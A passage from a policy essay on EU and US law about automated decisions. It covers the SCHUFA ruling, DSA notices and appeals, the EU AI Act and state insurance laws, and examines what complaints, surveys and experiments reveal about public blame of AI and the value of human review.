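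The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

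The ruling does not define "strongly". A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score is clearly covered, but an employer whose recruiters reject 70% of the applicants that a model ranks as weak may or may not be. The case was also slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's answer, which the German court then had to apply.

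The European Commission has since proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate a final text, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

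### Notices and appeals on platforms

Removing a post will often be too minor a decision for Article 22 to apply, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives social media users other rights. Article 17 of the text published by the Council of the EU covers the statements of reasons that platforms send when they remove a post, stop payments or suspend an account. Platforms must set out the facts, the rule or law they relied on and the ways to appeal. Where applicable, they must also explain how they used automated means in taking the decision, including whether software detected the content.

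Platforms don't owe a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which includes much of what people call spam. This exemption is awkward because a creator whom a platform wrongly accuses of spamming should still get a statement, but the platform will believe that it doesn't owe her one.

Article 20 requires platforms to let users appeal electronically and free of charge for at least six months, and to decide these appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The smallest companies are exempt. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, which cannot bind the platform but can make it pay her reasonable expenses if she wins.

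| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A prohibition with three exceptions and, where automation is allowed, safeguards such as human intervention |
| DSA Article 17 | Most restrictions on posts, payments and accounts, whoever or whatever decided | Reasons, including any use of automated means |
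| DSA Article 20 | The same kinds of restrictions, except on the smallest platforms | A free appeal that software alone may not decide |

Only Article 22 depends on whether a person or software made the original decision. A Facebook user has the same right to appeal even if she is wrong about which one removed her post.

How much human attention that appeal must receive is disputed. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that a person does not have to look at every complaint. They rely on the phrase "under the supervision of" and on an introductory passage in the Act, which they read as requiring human review of the complaint system as a whole. They also argue that moderators already work under quotas that leave no time for thought, so if given more cases they would mostly rubber-stamp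 the software's decisions. They would rather have a smaller, better-paid staff study representative samples of decisions and correct the software. They make an exception for people who lose a whole account, who they think should generally be able to talk to someone.

The practical argument is strong, but the legal one is less convincing. Article 20 applies "not solely" to the decisions on complaints, and it is hard to see how supervising the system could satisfy that condition if no person looked at the decision. Under their reading, a user could be right that no human had considered her appeal and still have no case.

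### Two misdirected complaints

Suppose a nurse posts a video about disposing of used needles safely, and a platform removes it for promoting drugs. A human moderator made the decision in 30 seconds. The nurse thinks only a machine could be so stupid, so she sends a one-sentence appeal asking for a human to look at the video. A second moderator applies the same guideline and upholds the removal.

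The nurse asked for a human review and has now had two, but her video is still gone. If the Article 17 notice had plainly stated that a moderator removed the video, and she had read and believed it, she could have used her appeal to explain that she is a nurse and that the video teaches people to avoid injuries. Under Article 20, a platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds for doing so. Because she was mistaken about who had made the decision, she asked for a human to look at the video instead, which gave the platform no grounds for a reversal.

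The opposite mistake may do more harm, and it leaves no record. A man in Frankfurt applies for a loan to replace his van. A bank employee calls him, apologises and says the bank can't help him this time. She sounds as if she has considered his application, but his credit score was too low, and she has never approved anyone with such a score. He assumes that she judged him and that he can do nothing about it.

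After the SCHUFA ruling, he has a good argument that the credit agency made an automated decision about him. He could ask for human intervention and an explanation of the score, and might find that the agency had confused him with someone who has a similar name. But he doesn't ask, because he thinks a person decided and doesn't know there was a score. The prohibition in Article 22 applies even if nobody invokes it, so the agency may be breaking the law whether he complains or not, but he has given the regulator no reason to investigate.

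The GDPR tries to deal with this by requiring organisations to tell people about such automated decisions. But the phone call will probably leave a stronger impression than a mention deep in the bank's or the agency's privacy notice.

### Why complaint counts mislead

A regulator who counted complaints would learn about the nurse and classify her complaint as one about AI, but would not learn about the man in Frankfurt. People who complain are an unusual group, and they decide for themselves what to name as the cause of the problem.

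The following invented example shows how much this could matter. Organisations make 1,000 mistaken decisions, 250 of them by AI and 750 by humans. The people affected can't see the difference, and 70% of them blame AI whoever or whatever was responsible. The share of complaints that mention AI then depends on how readily each group complains:

| How many people complain | Complaints blaming AI | Complaints blaming a human | Share blaming AI |
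|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of those who blame AI, 2% of those who blame a human | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| 5% of both | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 2% of those who blame AI, 10% of those who blame a human | 14 | 30 | 32% |

AI made 25% of the mistakes in every row. The first row would describe a public primed to complain about AI, for example because a petition is circulating. The last row is what we might expect from the findings on outrage, if angrier people complain more. It is also the closest to the true share, but only because people's reluctance to complain about AI happens to offset most of their tendency to blame it.

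The trend over time is no more reliable. If AI's mistakes doubled from 250 to 500, complaints in the first row would rise from 76 to 95, but the share blaming AI would stay at 92%. The figures would be the same if humans made the 250 extra mistakes instead. A regulator could therefore see that decisions had got worse, but not whether AI or humans were responsible.

The DSA requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, the grounds for those complaints, how long they take to decide them and how often they reverse their decisions. Reversals are better evidence of mistakes than complaints are, because the platform has admitted that it was wrong, but they still leave out everyone who did not appeal. To find out how often AI makes mistakes, a regulator would have to draw its own random sample of decisions, including those that nobody has challenged, and check each against the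 organisation's internal records.

Complaints are much better evidence that people lack an explanation than of who made the decision. They can establish that hundreds of people could not understand a notice or find a way to appeal, even without a record of who decided.

### The Oversight Board and the EFF

Meta's Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments from around the world in its first case about a banned account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta was permanently disabling their accounts or thought the stated reason was wrong. Many added that the decisions appeared automatic, even on appeal, and some complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments.

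The ban that the Board was reviewing was not automatic. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who twice passed the matter on to internal teams. The first time, Meta removed a sexual insult, and the second time, it found the threats and disabled the account. Her problem was the reverse of the commenters', since Meta had failed to act on the threats until she used her connections to get someone to look at them.

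The 750 comments are poor evidence of how often Meta bans people automatically. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Even at one billion, there would be fewer than one comment for every million disabled accounts. Many of those bans were legitimate, so far fewer than a billion people have a real grievance, but the commenters still selected themselves. The Oversight Board calls their experiences anecdotal.

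The Board upheld the ban and criticised Meta's wider system. Many of the faults it found were in rules written by people, so replacing Meta's models with human moderators would not fix them. For example, the threshold at which a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days is five strikes (recorded violations) on one Meta page and ten on another. On Instagram, Meta's only temporary penalty is to stop a user from broadcasting live, which many people never do, and the next step is a permanent ban. Meta had imposed the live-broadcast restriction on this account ten times.

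The Board set out principles for Meta and other companies, though it made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Under these principles, users should receive detailed reasons, learn what part automation played, and be able to explain in writing why they are appealing. The Board also wrote that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs the same inputs through the same automated process again. The same applies to human review. In the nurse's case, the second moderator had the same clip and guideline as the first, so there was little reason to expect a different answer.

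In the decision, users are entitled to know about the role of "automation", but McConnell's summary of these principles has them being told whether and how "AI" was used. Meta has a fixed rule of disabling accounts that reach a set number of strikes. If Meta followed McConnell's wording literally, it could tell someone banned under that rule that it had not used AI, and she might well conclude that a person had banned her.

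The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made similar demands the following month. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) lists eight recommendations for companies and lawmakers. The EFF wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit it for bias, and use it to assist human moderators instead of replacing them. It also wants human moderators to decide all appeals promptly, whether a person or software made the original decision. It asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, either directly or in effect.

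People could benefit from the EFF's demand on appeals without having to guess correctly, but it is the most expensive of the proposals. The Oversight Board wants companies to give priority to human review in "edge cases", where the right answer is unclear, and Griffin and Stallman would reserve individual attention mainly for people who lose their accounts. The disagreement is largely about whether platforms would hire enough moderators to give every appeal proper thought. The EFF's proposal would catch the most mistakes if they did, but if they gave the same staff more cases, each appeal might get 30 seconds, as the nurse's did.

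Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says civil society groups and lawmakers have sometimes called for more automation, or less, without understanding exactly what they were asking for. It partly blames the platforms, which have often refused to give details or made misleading statements.

### Whether notices help

Explanations seem to change what users do. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having another post removed later. Explanations written by human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which suggests that the reason matters more than who sends it. The study was observational, so moderators may have chosen to give explanations to users who were more likely to improve.

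Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, ran an experiment with people who were reporting posts, rather than people whose posts had been removed. They asked 2,936 Americans to choose one of seven offensive or harmful posts and report it, using one of 54 versions of a reporting form. At the end of the form, a third read that a team of human moderators would review the report, a third read that an automated moderator would, and the rest saw only a thank-you. Everyone then rated the process on three seven-point scales.

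Naming the reviewer made no measurable difference to any of the ratings. People thought a bot would be about as consistent as the alternatives (5.55 against 5.54), and they felt no better able to express themselves when a human would read the report. Nor did they find the process more transparent when they knew who would review it (5.30, against 5.32 for those who did not know). Showing the platform's rules in detail on the form did raise the transparency rating, from 5.15 to 5.44, and adding a text box for explaining the problem raised people's sense of having a say from 4.94 to 5.67.

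If a platform uses automated means to handle a report of illegal content, the DSA requires it to tell the person who made the report. Judging by this study, that information will have little effect on how fair people think the process is. But participants had nothing at stake and never learned what happened to their report, and the message about the reviewer was a line or two on a thank-you screen. Someone who has lost an account will probably read such a message more carefully.

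The text box made people feel heard before anyone had read what they wrote, much as control settings that did nothing made people more satisfied with an experimental feed. A platform could therefore add a text box to its appeal form, ignore what users type and still get better ratings. In comments at the end of Shim and Jhaver's survey, participants most often asked for timely notification of the outcome, which is harder to fake.

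Notices can also fail because people don't believe them. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026), 148 people took an online course in creative programming and received comments on their code, all written by the same language model. The researchers told two groups that the comments came from AI, and the comments arrived after five seconds in one group and after a minute in the other. They told a third group of 50 that the comments came from a human teaching assistant, and these also arrived after a minute. At the end, 23 of the 50 (46%) said they did not believe a human was responding.

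Those 23 people were right, because the label was false. But they did worse than people who were openly told that AI wrote the comments, producing simpler code (*d* = 0.77) and spending less time on the course (*d* = 0.70). Those who believed in the assistant, or were unsure, spent more time on the task than people who had waited equally long for AI (*d* = 0.61), though this result narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold. The comparison with the disbelievers is even weaker evidence, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and participants stated their belief only after the course. Some may have lost interest first and then decided that nobody was really reading their work.

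No group in this experiment received comments written by a human, so it can't show how often people disbelieve a true "human" label. A platform would need to know this before writing "a member of our team reviewed your appeal". The YouTube creators who dismissed the company's assurances may have been rejecting a true statement, and each false "human" label that people discover makes the true ones harder to believe. A platform's notices also depend on how it classifies its decisions. Facebook records none of its decisions as fully automated in the EU's database. If it tells users the same thing, its notices could mislead the people who trust them.

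In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which participants consistently had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not mention it. These included professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not remove the effect, though it was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought it accurate. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

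These experiments studied people who use AI in their own work, and an employer that screens applicants with it might face a larger or smaller penalty. But they show why organisations are tempted to keep quiet. Suppose an employer would lose 1.5 times as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing its use of AI. If it cares only about trust, it does better on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds (1 ÷ 1.5). An applicant with a standard rejection email has almost no way to expose the employer, so the chance is usually far lower. Voluntary disclosure will therefore be rare where it is most needed, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

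A notice can still succeed if it lowers trust, particularly if people trusted the organisation too much before. If the employee had told the man in Frankfurt that the bank refuses everyone whose credit score is below a cut-off, he would probably have thought less of the bank, but he would also have known to ask the credit agency for his file. The nurse would have known what to explain in her appeal if her notice had read "A moderator removed your video because it shows a syringe". The detail about the syringe would have helped her even if she had refused to believe that a moderator made the decision.

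## What the public asks governments to regulate

Complaints come only from people who felt wronged and took the trouble to write. Surveys also reach people who never complained, including those who didn't know they had reason to, and most respondents want governments to regulate AI. It is harder to tell what they take "AI" to mean, and whether they would want the same rules for a fixed cut-off or a careless recruiter.

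Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked about regulation in general. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, covers about 1,320 Americans in June and July 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, from Rutgers University, covers 5,154 Americans who answered online that July. Rutgers used a commercial panel instead of a random sample and weighted the answers to match the population. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025. HTN, a British health technology news site, reports on a 2026 EU survey about digital policy.

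| Survey | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether government efforts to regulate AI have been too weak, excessive or about right | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% about right |
| Rutgers | Strict regulation because of AI's risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Vigers and Lall | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
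| HTN | Careful regulation, or development without restrictions | 80% careful regulation, 15% no restrictions |

The wording probably explains much of the difference between 59% and 80%. Someone can want to keep rules on data security without wanting "strict" regulation of AI, and "careful" regulation is an easy choice when the alternative is no restrictions. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, cites the Gallup survey's finding that 97% agreed AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The 97% would include both people who want one rule about data breaches and people who want to ban AI from hiring.

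Americans' answers also depend on whether the question is about the current government. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. When Rutgers asked how strict regulation should be, the gap was five points (62% and 57%). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, this share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so the answers probably reflect people's opinion of the president as well as of AI.

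In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of hypothetical proposals for governing AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it put safety first, while the other two features each changed how often they chose it by only about three points.

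The 12-point gap (56% for safety against 44% for innovation) understates the preference for safety, because some pairs offered safety twice or innovation twice. If the researchers drew each proposal's features independently and with equal odds, half the pairs did this, and about 62% of people must have chosen safety when only one proposal offered it (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 62% = 56%). On the same assumption, only about 53% chose government over companies. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between the two. They evidently care much more about having safety rules than about who is in charge of them.

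Public support for regulating AI seems to hold even after people hear the other side. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but still favoured five proposals before Congress.

### Awareness of where AI is used

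People are far less aware of AI that makes decisions about them than of AI they can see. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research institutes, surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in October and November 2024. The sample came from a panel whose members were recruited at random. While 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

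Concern about the use of AI in welfare rose from 44% to 59% of the public in two years, although only 18% had heard of it before the survey. At least 41% were therefore worried about something they had just learned of. Their worry may be reasonable, but it is unlikely to come from misjudging who or what stopped their own benefits, because people seldom blame a system they have never heard of.

The survey describes AI for welfare eligibility as already in use, but whether it is depends on what counts as AI. Software calculates Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, largely from formulas set out in regulations. The government has also used a machine-learning model to flag some claims for possible fraud. A claimant who says she has never heard of AI assessing her eligibility may know the formulas well and be unaware only of the fraud model.

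Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) polled 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. Of these, 52% believed that financial companies use AI to approve or reject credit and loan applications, but only 16% thought they had personally encountered AI in an automated credit decision. Lenders have used credit scores for decades, and scoring companies build their formulas from data on past borrowers. These formulas are simple learned models, which means that a model must have been used in decisions about far more than 16% of Americans.

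Job applicants may instead overestimate how much employers use learned models, if Workday is right that more than four in five of the employers in its lawsuit had not switched on the disputed AI features. People can therefore underestimate the use of these models in one field and overestimate it in another, so it is risky to predict from a single survey how better information would change their demands.

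### Worry about AI

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest answers, from 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. Among them, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

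The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. If worry came mainly from automated decisions, we might expect it to have kept rising as more employers began to screen applicants with AI. The question is also about daily life in general, so someone who answers "more concerned" may be thinking of her job, her son's homework or a fake video of a politician.

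Using AI does not necessarily reassure people about it. In Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, compared with 50% of all adults.

### Support for specific rules

Legislators can learn more from questions about particular decisions than from questions about AI in general. Rutgers asked people about the use of AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and 45% to 54% would not let AI take any part. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final decision.

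The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a majority supports using robots and AI "to make decisions at work". Europeans sound much more relaxed than the Americans Rutgers surveyed, but this may reflect the questions more than a difference in attitudes. Rutgers asked about decisions that can change someone's life, while "decisions at work" could mean choosing which machine to service next. CEPIS's *New Eurobarometer Report* adds that 84% of Europeans in the same survey wanted careful management of AI at work to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

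Support is especially high for telling people when AI is involved. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of respondents wanted employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 72% of respondents consider it extremely or very important for doctors to tell patients when they use AI in their care. In the Consumer Reports survey, 77% also wanted a right to opt out of AI in major financial matters such as loans.

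Seventy-seven percent of Americans want a right to opt out of AI, but it would help only some people. Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years. If an applicant opted out of AI, an employee would review the same form, apply the same rule and refuse her.

A right to deal with a person can also depend on knowing whether an AI made the decision. Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reports a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 Americans, in which 79% wanted a legal right to deal with a person when an AI "decides against you". Under a law with that wording, an applicant with a standard rejection email would not know whether she had the right. Either a rule would first have to require disclosure that an AI made the decision, or the law would have to give her the same right even if a person rejected her.

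### How the word "AI" shapes the answers

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether people judge a system differently when only its name changes. In their main experiment, 622 people, mostly from the UK, read about an employee called Chris. For half of them, a system chose which machine parts Chris should check, and for the rest, it evaluated his call-centre work from recordings of his calls. The system decided without human intervention, and the researchers randomly called it an "algorithm", an "automated system", "artificial intelligence", a "computer program", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". Another group read that a manager had decided.

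Overall, people trusted an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and thought it fairer. They also trusted a "robot" more, but the researchers reported no such difference for a "computer program". When the task was assigning work, people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a manager, but they did not trust a "computer program" significantly more or less than the manager.

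The experiment had only about 44 people for each combination of name and task, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The "sophisticated statistical model" was rated best of all the names when it evaluated Chris's calls and worst when it assigned his work. The name made no difference to how people answered a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just.

In a separate experiment, 397 people described what they associated with ten such terms. They considered "artificial intelligence" more complex than an "automated system" and harder for humans to control than a "computer program". However, the term used did not significantly affect how well they expected the system to do 13 tasks compared with a human. People may therefore worry more about controlling a system when it is called AI, even if they don't expect it to perform worse.

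Langer and colleagues did not ask about regulation, but their results make it plausible that a poll about "algorithms" would find less demand for new laws than a poll about "AI". This inference is even weaker for "computer programs", which people trusted about as much as AI.

How a survey defines AI can also change what its answers mean. The Ada Lovelace Institute told respondents that AI means using computers for "complex tasks commonly thought to require human reasoning and logic". Deciding who qualifies for a benefit arguably fits that definition, even if the software only follows a formula. In the same survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Some of them may have been asking for laws that cover software applying fixed rules, such as Robodebt's averaging formula.

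Some people count routine automation as AI even when a survey question expressly excludes fixed rules. Consumer Reports asked whether people had ever used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following fixed rules that they had set up. About 40 people, or 1%, said yes, and most of those who explained their answer described routine automation such as overdraft protection and automatic transfers. That is too few people to show how the public uses the word "AI".

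### Whether the decision-maker changes what people ask for

Consumer Reports also asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan, and to choose what they would want in the explanation. Everyone answered once for a decision made with AI and once for a decision made by people alone, in random order. The answers were almost identical:

| What people would want | Decision made using AI | Decision made by people |
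|---|---|---|
| All the factors and how much each mattered | 63% | 61% |
| A more specific reason, such as three late payments | 49% | 50% |
| What to do differently next time | 48% | 50% |
| Why each factor is considered a risk | 43% | 39% |
| The specific data or rules used | 42% | 39% |
| A basic reason, such as too much debt | 35% | 37% |

Adding up the columns gives an average of 2.80 items for the AI decision and 2.76 for the human one. This is good evidence that people who wrongly blame AI for a refused loan want much the same explanation as they would if they knew a person had refused it. However, each respondent saw both questions, and some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. A stronger test would show each person only one version.

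Consumer Reports asked what information people would like to receive, while participants in the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues rated how strong the obligation to explain a decision should be. Those participants thought it should be stronger for an algorithm than for a recruiter. This seems to conflict with the Consumer Reports result, but people can want the same list of factors in both cases and feel more strongly that they should get it when software makes the decision.

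People disagree about whether decisions made by AI call for more legal protection. When Consumer Reports reminded people of their existing rights, such as the right to learn why a lender refused them credit, 43% said that protections should be the same whether or not AI is involved. Another 38% wanted more protection when AI makes the decision, 4% wanted less, and 14% were unsure. Believing that AI made a decision could therefore affect what the 38% demand, but it should matter much less to the 43%.

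Lundgren and Tallberg found that people were more likely to support regulating AI if they saw it as a high risk or knew more about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews studies in which support tended to rise when people learned of specific risks, including discrimination in automated decisions. A false story about AI plausibly has the same effect as a true one, so wrongly blaming AI for Robodebt would probably increase support for AI laws.

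Researchers have measured how people's trust and outrage change with who or what they are told made a decision, and how perceived risk relates to support for regulation. These surveys do not connect a person's mistaken belief about a particular decision to the law they then ask for, so that link is still an inference. An experiment could test it by giving all participants the same unfair refusal, randomly telling them that a model, a fixed rule or a human made the decision, and asking which regulations the government should introduce.

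The finding about knowledge is evidence against the idea that people want regulation only because they do not understand AI, but it does not show that they know when AI is used to make decisions about them. A job applicant can know how a language model works without knowing whether an employer used one to reject her. People's own estimates of their knowledge are also unreliable. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, yet on average they correctly judged only 49% of 12 statements about it, about the same as guessing "accurate" or "inaccurate" at random.

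### Where laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act applies to a system only if it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a recital excludes rules written solely by people. The Act therefore doesn't cover a filter that rejects every applicant with a six-month career gap, and it wouldn't cover Robodebt's formula.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that rank job applicants as "high-risk", along with those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, check the quality of their data and design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Employers and agencies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act still covers a ranking system if a recruiter approves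 its rankings without reading them. It does not apply to a recruiter who rejects applicants without using AI, even if she spends only ten seconds on each.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they agreed on 2 August 2028.

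California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates health insurers' use of any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary. The tool may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do so, after "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

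This wording covers software tools, so Cigna would gain nothing by arguing that its matching software is not AI. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would also have trouble showing that he had considered the patient's history. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time, and patients cannot see how long the doctor spent. The law also does not stop an insurer from refusing a treatment that the policy excludes, since that is not a question of medical necessity.

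Arizona went further in a law that took effect in July 2026. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must personally review the case and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on recommendations from any other source. The final text does not mention AI, and the limit on relying on recommendations applies equally to a model's score, a written guideline and a colleague's note.

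| Law | Fixed rule | Learned model | Hurried human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Does not apply if people wrote the whole rule | Applies, with the heaviest duties for uses such as hiring and credit | Does not apply to a person working without AI. If she signs off a high-risk model's output, the duties remain |
| California's SB 1120 | Applies to any software tool that reviews medical necessity | Applies in the same way | Must consider the patient's history and circumstances, but has no minimum time |
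| Arizona's insurance law | The medical director may not rely on it alone | The medical director may not rely on it alone | Must use independent judgement, but has no minimum time |

The law in this area is unsettled. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, with a definition of AI much like the EU's. The law covered AI that makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it, so an employer could not have avoided the law by having a person sign off on the decision. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

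According to the EU AI Act's recital, the definition of AI should distinguish it from simpler, traditional software. Legislators also had reasons to treat learned models separately, such as the difficulty of explaining their outputs. The record does not support the claim that the EU left out fixed rules because the public blames AI for everything. California's law would be an even worse example of public blame shaping regulation, because its wording applies whether or not anyone was right to call an insurer's software AI.

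### Whether human reviewers can do what these laws expect

People want a human involved even when that may not improve the result. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a person. Most (81%) preferred both AI and a human, while 14% preferred a human alone and 3% preferred AI alone.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that laws based on this preference often fail. Of the 41 policies he examined, some forbid decisions by software alone, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people do badly. They often accept wrong advice, and the software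 is frequently right when they overrule it.

A human reviewer can make automated decisions less accurate overall. If *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that she makes wrong, then the share of wrong decisions after her review is *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. She reduces errors only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one.

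Suppose that a reviewer corrects half of all wrong decisions and spoils a tenth of the right ones. What she achieves depends on which cases she sees:

| Cases she reviews | Wrong before review | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary decisions | 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 1,000 appeals | 400 | 200 | 60 | 260 |

The same person worsens the ordinary decisions but improves the appeals, because people appeal more often when something has gone wrong. These figures are invented and count every mistake equally, although wrongly stopping a benefit may do much more harm than wrongly paying it. They still suggest that a law requiring a human signature on every decision could do worse than a law guaranteeing a proper appeal.

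Green also objects that a weak safeguard can be worse than none. An agency may find it easier to buy a faulty algorithm if it can promise that an official will check the results. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, although she had little chance of preventing it. Green would require agencies to provide evidence in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

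The best reply to Green is that reviewers can catch errors under the right conditions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

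According to Sterz and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a reviewer must be able to change the outcome, understand enough about the system and the case, be in a fit state to exercise judgement, and intend to do the job. A Cigna doctor with the power to change refusals signed them in batches without opening the patients' files. The Dutch officials who checked high-risk benefit applications had the files but did not know why the model had flagged them.

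Even under good conditions, involving a human may not help if the software is better at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together performed worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better when the human was stronger than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger. The 81% in the Quinnipiac poll may therefore not get more accurate decisions, but they may also want somebody who can answer questions and take responsibility, which accuracy doesn't measure.

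Green and his critics therefore disagree more about what the law should assume than about what reviewers can do. A statute can require that reviewers have time, information and authority, as the AI Act partly does, but an agency has to pay for them. At six minutes a case, 100,000 reviews take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time employees for a year. At an hour a case, they take about 60 employees. The surveys measure whether people want a human to review decisions, but not how long they think the human should spend or how much they would pay for it.

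## Whether mistaken beliefs make that demand wrong

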